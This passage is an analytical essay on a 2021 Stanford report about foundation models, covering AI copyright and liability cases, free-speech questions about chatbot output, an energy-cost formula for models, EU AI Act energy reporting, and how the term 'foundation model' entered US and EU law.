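The researchers recommended combining these methods and asked lawmakers to consider a safe harbor, a rule that would protect developers who take strong precautions. An existing safe harbor covers websites that remove infringing material when its owner complains, but it was written for material that users upload and may not cover text generated by a company's own model. Lemley became counsel in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a case that artists brought over image generators, after the paper had reached a near-final draft. His role is relevant to the paper's proposal to limit developers' liability, although the paper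 also warns developers not to count on fair use.

Later cases support the emphasis on output. Anthropic had filters to stop Claude from reproducing books, and the authors who sued did not claim that infringing text had reached users. In the Meta case, even prompts designed to extract the authors' books produced no more than about 50 words of any one book. Both judges could therefore consider training without also having to excuse copied output. A developer whose model reproduced whole chapters would have a harder case to defend.

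### Liability for harm

Guha, Henderson and their co-authors expected courts to apply ordinary personal injury law if a model in a car or a hospital hurt someone. They did not know how courts would divide the blame among the model's developer, the company that built the product and the user. Using a model to screen job applicants or borrowers could also violate civil rights law. A government agency that uses a model to take away someone's liberty or property could face claims that it denied them a fair process.

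Courts have begun to answer the question about blame. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could sue the maker of screening software directly, on the theory that the company acted as an agent of the employers who used the software. The question about government was already less open than the others in 2021. In 2017, a judge in Texas let Houston teachers challenge a secret formula their school district used to rate them, because they had no way to check their scores.

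The 2021 report barely covers harm that a model does through words alone, and it doesn't mention Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) considers false accusations, help with crimes and advice that leads to a death. One of its examples is ChatGPT's false claim that Lemley had been found liable for stealing trade secrets. The model may have connected him with the crime because he writes about trade secrets.

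Henderson and colleagues argued that whether Section 230 protects a company from liability for its model's output depends on how developers build the system. The law protects a company against claims over information that someone else provided. A system that only quotes web pages resembles a search engine, so it has a better claim to protection than one that composes new sentences. Many products fall in between because they look up documents and then summarize them. A company that loses immunity isn't automatically liable. A plaintiff who sues over a false statement usually has to prove fault, which is difficult when a model has no intentions and nobody at the company saw the sentence. Henderson and colleagues opposed both blanket immunity and broad liability, and wanted rules that reward developers for making models safer.

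The James Madison Institute's *AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* reads Section 230 more generously, arguing that language models would probably qualify for protection because they remix and predict speech. This is hard to accept in a case like Lemley's, where no other person had supplied the accusation. Proving fault is a more serious obstacle to liability. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist hadn't believed it, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters could not show that the company was at fault.

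### Speech and authorship

Free speech law could give companies another defense. In 2021 it was unclear whether the First Amendment protects a model's output, and whether any such right would belong to the model or its programmers. Henderson, Lemley and Eugene Volokh, a scholar of free speech law, later wrote that they thought it would protect output in many common cases. Writing for Stanford HAI, Henderson pointed to users' right to receive information as well as companies' right to speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the Supreme Court had struck down a law that let the government hold back communist propaganda from the people it was addressed to. Henderson acknowledged that such protection would make it harder to hold companies liable when models cause harm. This applies to private lawsuits too, because the Supreme Court treats damages for speech as an exercise of state power, as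 the Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* explains.

Salib (2024) argues that AI output is not protected speech. His argument is strongest when nobody chose or even foresaw the words. It is weaker against claims based on the right to listen, since readers can value information whether or not a person wrote it.

The leading case so far left open whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs a service for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, and let most of the case continue, including claims that the app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle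 in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

Guha, Henderson and their co-authors noted in 2021 that copyright law didn't recognize computer programs as authors. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington also held that a copyrighted work must have a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026.

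In 2021 it was still unclear whether the person who wrote the program or the person who used it could claim copyright in the result. Thaler's case didn't decide that, because he had named only the machine as the author and raised his own claim to authorship too late. In January 2025 the Copyright Office said that a prompt alone generally gives the user too little control to count as an author, but that people can own what they add through editing or creative arrangement. A company that publishes an unedited picture from a chatbot may therefore be unable to use copyright to stop a competitor from copying it.

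## Energy costs and the report's path into regulation

Henderson, fellow student Lauren Gillespie and Dan Jurafsky discussed the carbon emissions from training models in the environment section of the 2021 report. People harmed by these emissions usually have no practical way to recover damages, whereas a copyright owner can sue a developer. The three recommended that developers reduce emissions wherever they can, weigh the remaining harm against the benefits before choosing a large model over a smaller one, and report their models' energy use, computing use and carbon emissions.

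### Reducing emissions and weighing costs

The cheapest way to reduce emissions is often to train the model where electricity is clean, as in Québec, which relies on hydropower, rather than in Estonia, which has relied on oil shale. Developers can train a model far from its users because no customer is waiting for a response. Distance matters more once the model is answering requests, because it adds delay. Henderson and his co-authors also recommended more efficient chips, less precise arithmetic, and small models trained to imitate large ones. They wanted cloud companies to make efficient settings the default. They had little faith in carbon offsets, since planting forests of a single tree species can reduce biodiversity and the carbon stored in the soil.

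For the emissions that remain, they proposed a formula for the overall value V of a model M, in dollars:

V(M) = S(M) − C(M) − E(M) − O(M)

- S(M) is the model's net benefit to society and the environment, for example from better healthcare, access to justice or conservation.
- C(M) is the social cost of the carbon emitted, an estimate in money of the future harm it will do. The authors cited $105 per metric ton, the US Environmental Protection Agency's upper estimate from 2017, in 2007 dollars.
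- E(M) is the cost of energy. They gave the average US household price in April 2021, about 13.76 cents per kilowatt-hour, and suggested adding the cost of any strain on the grid.
- O(M) covers other environmental effects, such as pollution from chip factories and climate damage that the social cost of carbon leaves out.

Their main example is a translation service. They estimated that a slightly more efficient model, used at commercial scale, could save between 78 and 12,768 kg of carbon dioxide a day, depending on the power grid. At $105 a ton, the saving is worth about $8 to $1,340 a day, or $3,000 to $489,000 a year. The EPA's central estimate in 2023 was $190 a ton, which would raise the top figure to about $2,400 a day. The grid matters far more than the price per ton, because it changes the result by a factor of more than 160.

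Carbon at this price could hardly ever outweigh the benefits of a popular model. A kilogram of carbon dioxide costs 10.5 cents, and even a coal plant emits only about a kilogram per kilowatt-hour, so the carbon costs less than the electricity at household prices, though data centers often pay less. The carbon would change the result only if a model had very little value or did a lot of the other damage in O. S is also the hardest term to measure. Nobody knows how many dollars better access to justice is worth, so a company that wants to release a model can always assume an S large enough to justify it.

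Henderson and his co-authors anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledged that estimates of many of the terms can differ by orders of magnitude, and said that the existence and relative importance of each effect matter more than its exact dollar value. This is a good defense of the formula as a checklist, but nobody can judge relative importance without at least rough numbers, and the ones they supplied make carbon look minor.

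The formula works better for choosing between two models that do the same job. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* also raises the question of whether a simpler and cheaper model would bring comparable benefits. If it would, S is the same for both and cancels out, so the more efficient model is better however much S is worth. But a small difference in quality can reverse that result. For a service with 100 million requests a day, an improvement worth slightly more than a thousandth of a cent per request would outweigh the $1,340.

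A single total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Poorer communities may suffer more from climate change while wealthier ones use the model. Henderson and his co-authors therefore wanted developers to look at how V is distributed across the population. They also wanted developers to do much more to reduce emissions if the developer benefits and the people harmed will never use the model.

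### When a shared model saves energy

A foundation model takes a lot of energy to train, but it can save energy later if many people adapt it instead of training their own models from scratch. Henderson and his co-authors illustrated this with BERT. Suppose that its original training uses energy P, adapting it to one task uses F, and training a separate model for that task uses T. For n tasks, BERT uses less energy overall when

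P + nF < nT, or n > P / (T − F).

Using figures from earlier studies, Henderson and his co-authors estimated that training BERT took about 80 times as much energy as the model saves on each task, so it breaks even after about 80 tasks. Everyone's tasks count toward the total, and BERT was free to download, so it must have passed 80 easily. A company that trains a model only for its own use has to break even on its own tasks alone, and the count restarts when it trains a replacement from scratch.

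The estimate covers only training and adaptation, not inference, the energy used to answer requests. This is a serious omission for a popular model. If BERT needs more energy per request than the small model it replaces, heavy use could cancel the savings from training. The report's other figures show how large inference emissions can be. By its estimates, training one BERT model emits as much carbon as 40 trees absorb in ten years. On the dirtiest grid, the more efficient translation model would save as much carbon each day as 211 trees absorb in ten years.

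They called the example hypothetical and warned that some foundation models may never become more efficient than the alternative. Having fewer parameters doesn't guarantee lower energy use either, because a developer may need many trial runs to find settings that work.

### Energy reporting

These calculations are possible only if developers publish their figures. Henderson and his co-authors mostly hoped to change professional habits and did not propose a law. They suggested that conferences either award badges to papers that report energy use or require every submission to report it, and that people lobby large companies to be more open.

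The EU AI Act, passed after the 2021 report, requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document the computing used in training and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" (Annex XI). A developer that doesn't know the energy figure may estimate it from the amount of computing used. The requirement took effect in August 2025, but developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

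The public doesn't see these figures. Developers give the documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. A separate list, the EU AI Act's *Annex XII*, covers what developers must tell businesses that build on their models, and it doesn't include energy. Bommasani, Hau and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, counted 25 requirements for general-purpose models and found that only one, a summary of the training data, calls for publication.

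The documentation also isn't enough to calculate emissions, because Annex XI doesn't require developers to say where they trained the model. The translation example shows how much emissions depend on the grid. During the final negotiations, Stanford CRFM (2023), the center behind the 2021 report, had proposed a stronger rule. It would have required developers to publish the energy used and the carbon emitted in development, or else who ran the hardware and where, so that outsiders could estimate both. The center expected this to cost developers very little.

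Annex XI is also unclear about inference, since "energy consumption of the model" could mean training, use or both. The transparency chapter of the European Commission's code of practice (2025) explains how developers can meet the documentation rules. Its form covers the energy used in training, but for inference it covers only the computing needed for a sample task. In 2026 the Commission consulted on how to measure energy across a model's whole life, including inference. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the results may also lead to an energy and emissions label for AI.

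What the public knows still depends largely on what companies volunteer. In 2023 Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, compared developers' practices with the rules that the European Parliament had just adopted. Most did poorly on disclosing computing and energy use, according to The Decoder. Some companies have since published figures:

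- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but didn't explain the calculation.
- Mistral, a French developer, reported in July 2025 that training its Large 2 model and running it for 18 months had produced emissions equivalent to 20,400 tons of carbon dioxide.
- Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours and caused emissions equivalent to 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide.

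These figures aren't comparable, because Mistral's includes training and Google's doesn't. Google's emissions figure is also lowered to account for the clean energy the company buys, and a median is a poor guide to the longest and most demanding requests. Still, the figures can fill in part of Henderson's formula. At the 2021 prices, a million typical Gemini prompts would cost about $33 in electricity and $3 in carbon. Mistral's emissions would cost about $2.1 million.

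California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, doesn't require developers to report energy use. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires them to publish details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

### The definition in law

The definition of "foundation model" has had a clearer path into law than energy reporting. In June 2023 the European Parliament wrote the term into its version of the AI Act. That October, a White House executive order on AI covered "dual-use foundation models". The final AI Act used "general-purpose AI model" instead, but "foundation model" was later used again in SB 53. The table compares the wording and shows how each definition applies to BERT, the 2021 report's first example.

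| Text and term | Training | Range of uses | Size or risk | Does it cover BERT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 report: foundation model | "broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" | Adaptable to "a wide range of downstream tasks" | No test | Yes |
| European Parliament, 2023: foundation model | "broad data at scale" | "designed for generality of output"; adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks" | No test | Probably |
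| EU AI Act, 2024: general-purpose AI model | Includes models trained on much data "using self-supervision at scale" | "significant generality"; competent at "a wide range of distinct tasks" | A billion parameters is a sign of generality | Probably not |
| White House, 2023: dual-use foundation model | "broad data; generally uses self-supervision" | "applicable across a wide range of contexts" | Tens of billions of parameters and a serious security risk | No |
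| SB 53, 2025: foundation model | "a broad data set" | "Designed for generality of output"; adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks" | No test, but most duties apply only to larger "frontier models" | Probably, but not as a frontier model |

BERT would probably have met the Parliament's definition, though it fits awkwardly because its only output before adaptation is a guess at a missing word. The Parliament excluded pretrained models that developers can't adapt to a wide range of tasks, but developers can adapt BERT to many.

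The final EU Act requires that a model be "capable of competently performing" many tasks, while the earlier definitions required only that people could adapt it to them. BERT would probably fail that test without further training. Under the Act's preamble, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. BERT's larger version has 340 million, though the preamble doesn't strictly exclude smaller models. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission added another rough test, under which a model counts as general if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. BERT's training took less than a hundredth of that, and it wasn't designed to generate text.

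The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues note in *Lineage Entries*, a collection of commentaries on legal definitions of AI, that a model which only transcribes speech falls outside the rules however much computing went into it. They also point out that the Commission didn't explain what "competently" means. The Act doesn't define "AI model" either. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) criticizes such gaps because regulators need to separate the duties of a model's developer from those of companies that build products with it.

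California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later training. GPT-3, the 2021 report's other main example, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>. It would pass the EU's rough test for a general-purpose model but fall far short of California's threshold.

President Trump revoked the American order on January 20, 2025, and his own 2026 order on advanced AI refers to "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

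### Tracing influence

The environment section of the 2021 report, which Henderson co-wrote, and Annex XI of the EU AI Act both call for figures on computing and energy. This overlap is not enough to credit the section with shaping the law. The wording is too ordinary to suggest copying, Annex XI leaves out carbon emissions and efforts to reduce them, and there is no clear evidence that the drafters used the report.

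There is also no good evidence that the drafters used the environment section. The European Parliament had its own reason to act, since reliable information on AI's energy use was limited. When Stanford CRFM proposed its disclosure rules, it traced the energy item to an amendment by the Parliament. It said its main scholarly inspirations were model cards (short public descriptions of a model), the similar ecosystem cards, and its own Foundation Model Transparency Index. Legislators seldom cite their academic sources, so the lack of a citation doesn't rule out influence. But Henderson and others had called for energy reporting in papers published before 2021, and a drafter could have found the idea in any of those.

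There is much better evidence that the definition came from the report. The American order repeats the 2021 report's "broad data" and its statement that such models "generally" use self-supervision, a qualification missing from the Parliament's definition. The order's drafters therefore probably worked from Stanford's wording, directly or through another document. Shortly before the order, the National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the president, had cited the 2021 report in its *FAQs on Foundation Models and Generative AI* (2023).

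California's wording seems to have come by way of Europe. SB 53 has the same three conditions as the Parliament's text, in the same order, and uses the same unusual phrase, "distinctive tasks". Lenhart and colleagues trace its definition to the 2021 report and think the EU debate probably influenced how it was changed. There was also a personal connection. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, he convened experts to propose a policy, and Bommasani was one of the two lead writers of their report. According to the California State Assembly, SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations.

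Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the AI Act's definition closely matches the 2021 original, and that they had worked extensively with legislators after the Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. They have an interest in the connection, but the wording supports them, since "self-supervision at scale" appears in the 2021 definition and the final Act but not in the Parliament's definition. The Stanford report probably gave legislators some of their vocabulary, but that doesn't mean it led the EU to regulate these models. ChatGPT probably gave legislators the reason to do so, and Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, emphasize how its sudden popularity took them by surprise. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* attributes the final rules mainly to proposals from the Commission and the Spanish presidency,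 with substance taken from the Parliament's text.

The definition that spread comes from the report's unsigned introduction, and there is no evidence that Henderson wrote it. None of the four legal texts includes the law section's condition that a model adapt with little supervised learning.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a later paper that Henderson co-wrote with many others, argued that governments should judge openly released models by the risk they add beyond what closed models and existing tools such as web search already pose. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, cited the paper in a July 2024 report that advised against immediate restrictions on open models.
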